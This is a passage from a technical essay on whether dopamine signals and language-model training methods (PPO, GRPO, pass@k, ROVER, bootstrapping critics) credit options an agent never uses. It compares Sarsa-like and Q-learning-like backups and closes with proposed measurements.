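Mistakes could also make a Sarsa learner look like a Q-learner. If a rat goes to the worse well because it has misremembered which is better, it expects the better reward, so Sarsa's target is high, like Q-learning's. Such mistakes are plausible when the wells keep switching. But a rat making one should have kept expecting the better reward, and the firing came to reflect the worse one before the rat moved.

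Mistakes may matter more in two other rat studies that Hollon discusses, by Day and colleagues (2010) and Sugam and colleagues (2012). In both, the dopamine signal was similar whichever option the rat chose, and it did not later shift toward the chosen option's value. When the rats occasionally chose the worse option, they may have been making mistakes, or they may have been exploring, which could have added a bonus to the signal. Hollon also suggests that long training under fixed conditions may make the signal look more like Q-learning's. The rats in both studies had trained for at least 14 sessions with the better lever always on the same side. When the same laboratory later changed the rewards within each session, the signal reflected the value of the chosen option. But long training alone can't explain the difference, because the monkeys of Morris and colleagues were also heavily trained,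 on reward probabilities that stayed the same for weeks, and their neurons still reflected the value of the chosen option.

Dopamine could also match an animal's choices because it influences them. Morris and colleagues concluded instead that other parts of the brain make the decision and pass it on to the dopamine neurons. But in *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, a 2026 study of monkeys, increasing the dopamine input to the ventral striatum changed which objects the animals chose. If natural variations in dopamine have the same effect, a weak signal might sometimes lead an animal to choose the worse option, rather than result from that choice. The signal would then match the chosen option even if the animal did not learn by Sarsa.

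### Comparing the rules with models

Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013), in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, simulated Sarsa, Q-learning and a rule that averages over the options, and compared the results with the rat recordings of Roesch and colleagues. When they fitted the models to the rats' choices, every rule's prediction errors settled faster than the dopamine activity did. The learned value matched the activity better than the error, but it could not explain why firing dropped when a reward failed to arrive. Bellot and colleagues suggest that these neurons may signal both value and error. If so, a strong response to the free-choice odor is not necessarily the error of a Q-learning update.

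*Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (Bernklau, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the most recent direct comparison. Mice heard a sound and licked one of two spouts for water. At first, the correct spout depended on where the sound came from. Later, without warning, it depended on the sound's pitch. The old and new rules required the same response in half the trials after this change and opposite responses in the other half.

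The mice kept following the old rule at first. When the two rules conflicted, a correct response therefore meant choosing the spout that the mouse had learned to value less. If the old rule had taught the mouse to value the right spout at 1 and the wrong one at 0, the targets on correct trials are:

| Old and new rules | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict | 1 | 0 |

In the ventral striatum, the sound triggered less dopamine release on correct trials when the rules conflicted, as Sarsa predicts. Bernklau and colleagues found that their data "clearly favored SARSA" at this stage. They suggest that the task may have contributed to this result, because the rules changed so rarely that the mice had little reason to explore.

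However, their Sarsa model had to discard what it had learned about outcomes at each rule change, while keeping the values that guided the choice of spout. It also failed to match the dopamine signals from mice that were new to the task and mostly licked one side. Values that ignored the mouse's actions fitted those signals better, so dopamine may not follow a single rule throughout learning.

### Passing over an option is different from never using it

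If dopamine follows Sarsa, an option the animal passes over does not affect the dopamine signal on that trial. When a monkey choosing between pictures worth 0.75 and 0.25 picks the worse one, the signal would be the same as if the better one had been absent. Under Q-learning, the presence of the better picture would raise the signal by 0.5.

Over many trials, Sarsa still gives the better picture credit. If a monkey picks it 75% of the time, the average target is 0.625, compared with 0.25 if only the worse picture were available. The difference of 0.375 is the better picture's credit, and it matches the credit formula, 0.75 × (0.75 − 0.25). A dopamine signal that tracks each choice is therefore compatible with substantial credit for any option the animal often uses.

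The same formula would give no credit to an option that the animal never uses, but these experiments did not test such an option. The monkeys saw each picture alone on many trials, and the rats had to take each reward on forced trials. Hollon's 4-pellet lever comes closest to a valuable option that goes unused, because rats often avoided it when it required a lot of work. But half of the trials in his main task were forced, split equally between the levers, so the rats used even the less preferred lever on at least a quarter of all trials.

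The signals at the cue also may not have taught the animals anything. Niv and colleagues note that the monkeys were so well trained that they learned nothing during the recordings. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (2020) found that learning in mice depended on the dopamine error at the outcome but not on the earlier signal of predicted value.

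A more direct test would let animals choose between two places that are identical except that one also has a better reward, which the animals know about but never take, like exit y in the junction J. If they preferred that place, it would suggest that they value it for an option they do not use.

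## Which backups train the critics of language models?

Most published methods for training language models use responses that the model itself writes. The two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO, estimate how well the model performs under its current policy, and neither uses a maximizing backup. Some newer methods assign credit in other ways.

### How PPO and GRPO judge a response

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and each token is an action. On math problems, the reward usually comes only at the end and is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

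Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, trains a critic alongside the model. As Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) explain in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the critic estimates the expected reward at each token. The learner compares these estimates with what happened and computes an advantage for each token. It then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. With no discounting and a reward only at the end, the advantage at step t is

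A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

At the last step, the reward replaces the next estimate. The parameter λ sets how much the advantage relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the advantage is the change in the critic's estimate from one token to the next. At λ = 1, the later estimates cancel, leaving R − V(s_t), the final reward minus the critic's estimate.

The critic's target has a separate λ, which recent systems typically set to 1, making the target the reward that the response eventually receives. If the model reaches a correct answer from some point 3 times in 10, the critic's estimate at that point approaches 0.3. With a lower λ, the target also includes the critic's later estimates, but only for text that the model wrote.

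Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, has no critic. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and response i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − r̄)/σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. The average r̄ estimates what the prompt is worth under the model's current policy.

Such a value is specific to one model. *V₀* (2026), a paper on value models, describes a partial math solution whose value is about 0 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and about 1 for one with 4 billion. The value of the best possible continuation would be the same for both. It would also be close to useless for telling good steps from bad ones, because almost any unfinished solution has some continuation that reaches the right answer, if only by starting over, and so nearly every state would have a value of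 1.

### What developers use

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, made GRPO popular. According to Wei and colleagues, most open projects then dropped critics. GRPO remained common in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it to train specialist models, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) describe variants of it.

Critics have returned mainly for long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a learned critic and helped train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters. *KAT-Coder-V2.5* (2026) uses PPO partly because it can assign credit to single turns, for example to penalize one faulty tool call. *T1* (2026), a report on agents that work in a computer terminal, gives another reason to use a critic. GRPO learns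 nothing from a group of responses that all fail or all succeed, and each response on a long task takes a lot of computation.

Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On math problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 or more. With terminal agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. A critic therefore helps most when each update uses few responses. These reports mostly cover open models, so developers of the strongest closed models may use other rules.

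### A continuation the model never writes

Suppose a model can solve a problem by method x, which works half the time, or by method y, which always works, but it always picks x. In a group of eight responses, four are correct, so GRPO's average reward is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. A PPO critic also learns a value of 0.5. These numbers would be the same if y did not exist, so y gets no credit. Q-learning with an accurate estimate for y would value the problem at 1 and give y a credit of 0.5.

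Language models give almost every token some probability, so in practice an unused method is one too rare to show up in the data. If the model uses y in one of every 100 responses, the problem's value is 0.505, and about 8% of groups contain y. In those groups, the response that uses y gets a positive advantage unless all eight responses are correct. The advantages of responses that use x average about zero or slightly less. Training therefore makes y more common, and it soon stops being an unused option.

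A PPO critic can still generalize, so if the model uses y on other problems, the critic may value this problem as if the model would use y here too.

### Older data without a maximum

Much of this training is slightly off-policy, because a response may come from an older version of the model. Some responses take far longer to write than others, so many systems keep generating while the model updates. In Mellum2's training, responses are at most two training steps old. K2-Horizon's developers kept the delay to one update for some models and let it vary for others.

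To correct for this, the learner uses importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. K2-Horizon's developers cap the ratio at 2. In their math experiments, Hou and colleagues ignore tokens whose ratio is below 0.7 or above 6. These limits prevent very large updates but leave some bias toward the older version's behavior. If the older version never chose y, the data contain no samples of y to reweight.

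None of these steps takes a maximum over options. A critic trained on such data estimates the value of a mixture of recent versions of the model, not the value of the best available behavior.

### Critics that bootstrap

Q-learning for language models goes back at least to implicit language Q-learning, from 2022. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that this method applies implicit Q-learning's uneven loss to recorded text, so its values can approach the value of the best recorded continuation. The method then weights each action by exp(βA), where A is the action value minus the state value. With β at 1 and accurate values, exit y in the junction J gets 2.7 times the weight of exit x. The method can therefore credit an option that the recorded behavior rarely used and make the new policy use it.

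Newer critics for agents often bootstrap without using Q-learning's update rule. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a critic that evaluates actions in words. Its backup uses single steps of recorded experience, so the critic can learn from old data.

*Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) relies on the critic more than PPO usually does, using its scores in place of the final reward. The model starts from part of an earlier response and writes several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens. The critic scores the end of each one, and the model learns to favor those with above-average scores. The average score also becomes the critic's new target for the starting point. If three continuations score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the target is 0.5, whereas a maximizing backup would use 0.9.

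The method uses the critic only on problems where the critic's recent errors were small. It scored 20.57% on a test of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 18.50% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. Without the check on each problem, the model stopped improving early because it was also learning from inaccurate scores.

A critic can also be used after training. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that sample several possible actions at each step and take the one to which the critic gives the highest value. The critic estimates action values for the original policy, so the maximum is taken when the agent acts, not in the backup. An agent with the old habit in J would now take y there but still prefer the corridor K, as it would after one round of improvement on fixed records.

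Choosing this way works only if the critic ranks actions correctly. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, sampled different actions from the same point in a task and continued each one several times to see how well it turned out. PPO's critic ranked the actions reasonably well near the end of a task, but little better than chance far from the end. They added a second output, trained on the outcomes of the agent's own attempts, that predicts whether the agent will complete the task. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points over the methods they compared.

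### Rewarding the best of several responses

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, used it as the reward in training. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it equals

1 − (1 − p)^k

The maximum here is taken over responses that the model wrote, so a method it never tries still gets no credit. A method it sometimes tries can get more. Suppose method x solves half of all problems, method y solves the other half, and the model can't predict which will work. With one response per problem, always using x succeeds half the time, and so does any mixture of the two. With two responses, only one of which has to be correct, always using x still succeeds 50% of the time, but an even mixture succeeds 75% of the time, so using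 y as well adds 25 percentage points.

In the simplest version, every response in a group gets the reward of the best one, so a wrong response can profit from a correct one beside it. *RSPO* (2025) calls this "hitchhiking". Chen and colleagues' final version averages over all the groups of k that the learner could form from the responses. With eight responses and k = 4, a correct response gets these advantages:

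| Correct responses out of 8 | Ordinary training | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0 |

The advantages of wrong responses shrink in the same proportion. On a given problem, pass@4 training therefore pushes the model in the same direction as ordinary training, but less strongly as the model improves. Once five of the eight responses are correct, any group of four includes a correct one and the push stops, so the model can keep methods it uses less often.

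Chen and colleagues report these scores on a set of logic puzzles, as the percentage solved with one response and with k responses:

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 |
| Ordinary | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 |

The gain is large for the smaller model and slight for the larger one. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains why single responses can get worse. Pass@k training gives more weight to hard problems, and updates that help with those may hurt performance on easier ones.

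### Values for a model that writes at random

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, estimate values for a policy that picks every token at random. Averaging over random choices ranks J below K, so it can mislead an agent that would take y. He and colleagues proved that it finds an optimal policy if a task meets these conditions:

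- Each action has a fixed result.
- The possible responses form a tree, so different choices never lead back to the same state.
- The only reward comes at the end, and it is either zero or one fixed positive amount.

Writing a solution to a math problem fits this description. Each token extends the text in a fixed way, and the final answer is right or wrong. The random policy's value for a token is proportional to the chance that continuing with random tokens leads to a correct answer. This value is positive if at least one correct answer is still reachable and zero otherwise. An agent that always picks the token with the highest value therefore keeps a correct answer reachable and ends at one.

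He and colleagues illustrate this with three-letter strings made from the letters A to D. Four strings are correct: ACD, BDC, CAB and DBA. Of the 16 strings that start with A, one is correct, so A is worth 1/16 as the first letter. After A, the letter C is worth 1/4 and the others are worth nothing. After AC, the letter D is worth 1.

These values credit unused options. If ACB were also correct, A would be worth 2/16, even though a greedy agent writes only one of the two correct strings. Q-learning would value A at 1 whether one or both strings were correct.

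The result fails if actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose one action leads to ten continuations, one that always succeeds and nine that always fail, while another action succeeds half the time whatever the agent does next. Under the random policy, their values are 0.1 and 0.5, so a greedy agent takes the second, although the first would let it succeed every time. Unequal rewards cause the same kind of error, as the choice between J and K shows. He and colleagues acknowledge that tool calls and feedback during a task may violate their conditions, and both are common in agents' work.

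Exact values would also be useless for real text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the chance of randomly writing one particular ten-token ending is below 1 in 10⁵¹. The practical algorithm, ROVER, instead represents an action value as the change in the token's log probability since the latest batch of responses. Its target adds the response's reward, minus the group's average, to the mean of these values over all possible next tokens. He and colleagues report the following average scores on seven tests, six in mathematics and one in science:

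| Method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.3 | 28.8 |
| PPO | 32.9 | 38.2 |
| GRPO | 35.3 | 39.7 |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | 34.8 | 41.1 |
| ROVER | 36.5 | 48.4 |

When the researchers removed the average over next tokens, responses became short and uniform, and the model solved far fewer problems when it had many attempts. But ROVER's values restart from zero with every new batch, so they can hardly be the success rates in the proof. The average may help mainly by keeping the model's choices varied. The scores show that the algorithm works on these tests, but they don't show that the model has learned what each option is worth when the rest of the response is written at random.

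### How a critic's values reach behavior

Developers usually discard PPO's critic after training, so it can affect behavior only through the updates it helped to make. With λ = 1, the critic's estimate is a baseline that the learner subtracts from the reward. A baseline b(s) that depends only on the state doesn't change the expected update, because its contribution is

Σ π(a|s) b(s) ∇log π(a|s) = b(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

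If a critic overrates a state because of an option the agent never uses, every action there gets an advantage that is too low by the same amount. These errors cancel on average because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient, but they still make individual updates noisier. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns that a baseline whose errors don't cancel can steer training toward a worse policy.

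With λ below 1, the critic's errors no longer cancel. Suppose an agent chooses between a door to J and a door to K. It earns 0.92 on average in J and 1 in K, but the critic wrongly values J at 2. If the agent leaves each room in one step, the door to J has an average advantage that exceeds the other door's by 1 − 1.08λ:

| λ | Advantage of J's door minus that of K's door |
|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 |
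| 0.9 | +0.03 |
| 0.95 | −0.03 |
| 1 | −0.08 |

At λ = 0, the critic's error makes the agent learn to prefer J. At λ = 0.95, the actual rewards outweigh the error, but only because J is so close to the end. With 100 more steps to go, the reward would have a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

Some developers therefore raise λ for longer responses. Wei and colleagues calculate that the final reward keeps at least about 51% of the weight at the setting Hou and colleagues use. Up to about half of a critic's error could still enter the estimate at the start of a long response.

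Wei and colleagues also measured how bootstrapping affects updates for a simulated running robot. They used about two million attempts to estimate the direction that would improve the policy fastest. PPO's average update was always less aligned with that direction than GRPO's, and heavy bootstrapping made the alignment worse as training went on. Light bootstrapping did little harm, and in their control tasks it gave almost the same final scores as λ = 1.

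A critic can also affect the policy through shared weights. Wen and colleagues use one network both to write text and to estimate values, and *SAPO* (2026) likewise combines the policy with state and action values. Training the critic then changes weights that the policy also uses to choose tokens, even if the critic serves only as a baseline.

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value, as a Q-learning agent does, has no such filter, so the critic's errors directly affect its choices.

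### Which measurements are missing

PPO and GRPO have no maximizing backup, so such a backup cannot be the basis for claiming that ordinary training makes language models value options they do not use. The claim could instead be based on a critic that generalizes too widely and whose errors reach the policy. GRPO has no trained critic, so the evidence there would have to come from the model itself.

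A model can contain information about an option's value without acting on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear readouts to predict action values from the internal activity of three language models. The readout identified the best action while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of situations in a grid task and 40% to 44% of comparisons in a simulated web shop. Shifting the activity along the readout's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices, although a different intervention raised one model's shopping reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

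The researchers trained these readouts on values they had calculated, so the readouts show what information is present in the model but not which outcomes training led it to pursue. They also compare actions within one situation, whereas credit for an unused option requires comparing two situations that differ only in that option.

Researchers could test how a language model's critic values an unused option by giving the model two copies of a coding task, one with an extra tool that the model never calls. They would need to keep the PPO critic and compare its values for the two copies. They would also need to have the model complete both copies many times to check that the tool doesn't change its reward. They could then train the same model with GRPO and with a Q-learning critic to see whether the backup affects how much reward the model gives up to keep the tool.

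In small games, the critic's part of this test could use exact values. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) samples 16 possible next actions in each situation of FrozenLake, a simple grid game, and scores them by their exact optimal values. Researchers could also calculate the exact values under the model's own policy, then check which set of values a trained critic matches for options the model does not use.
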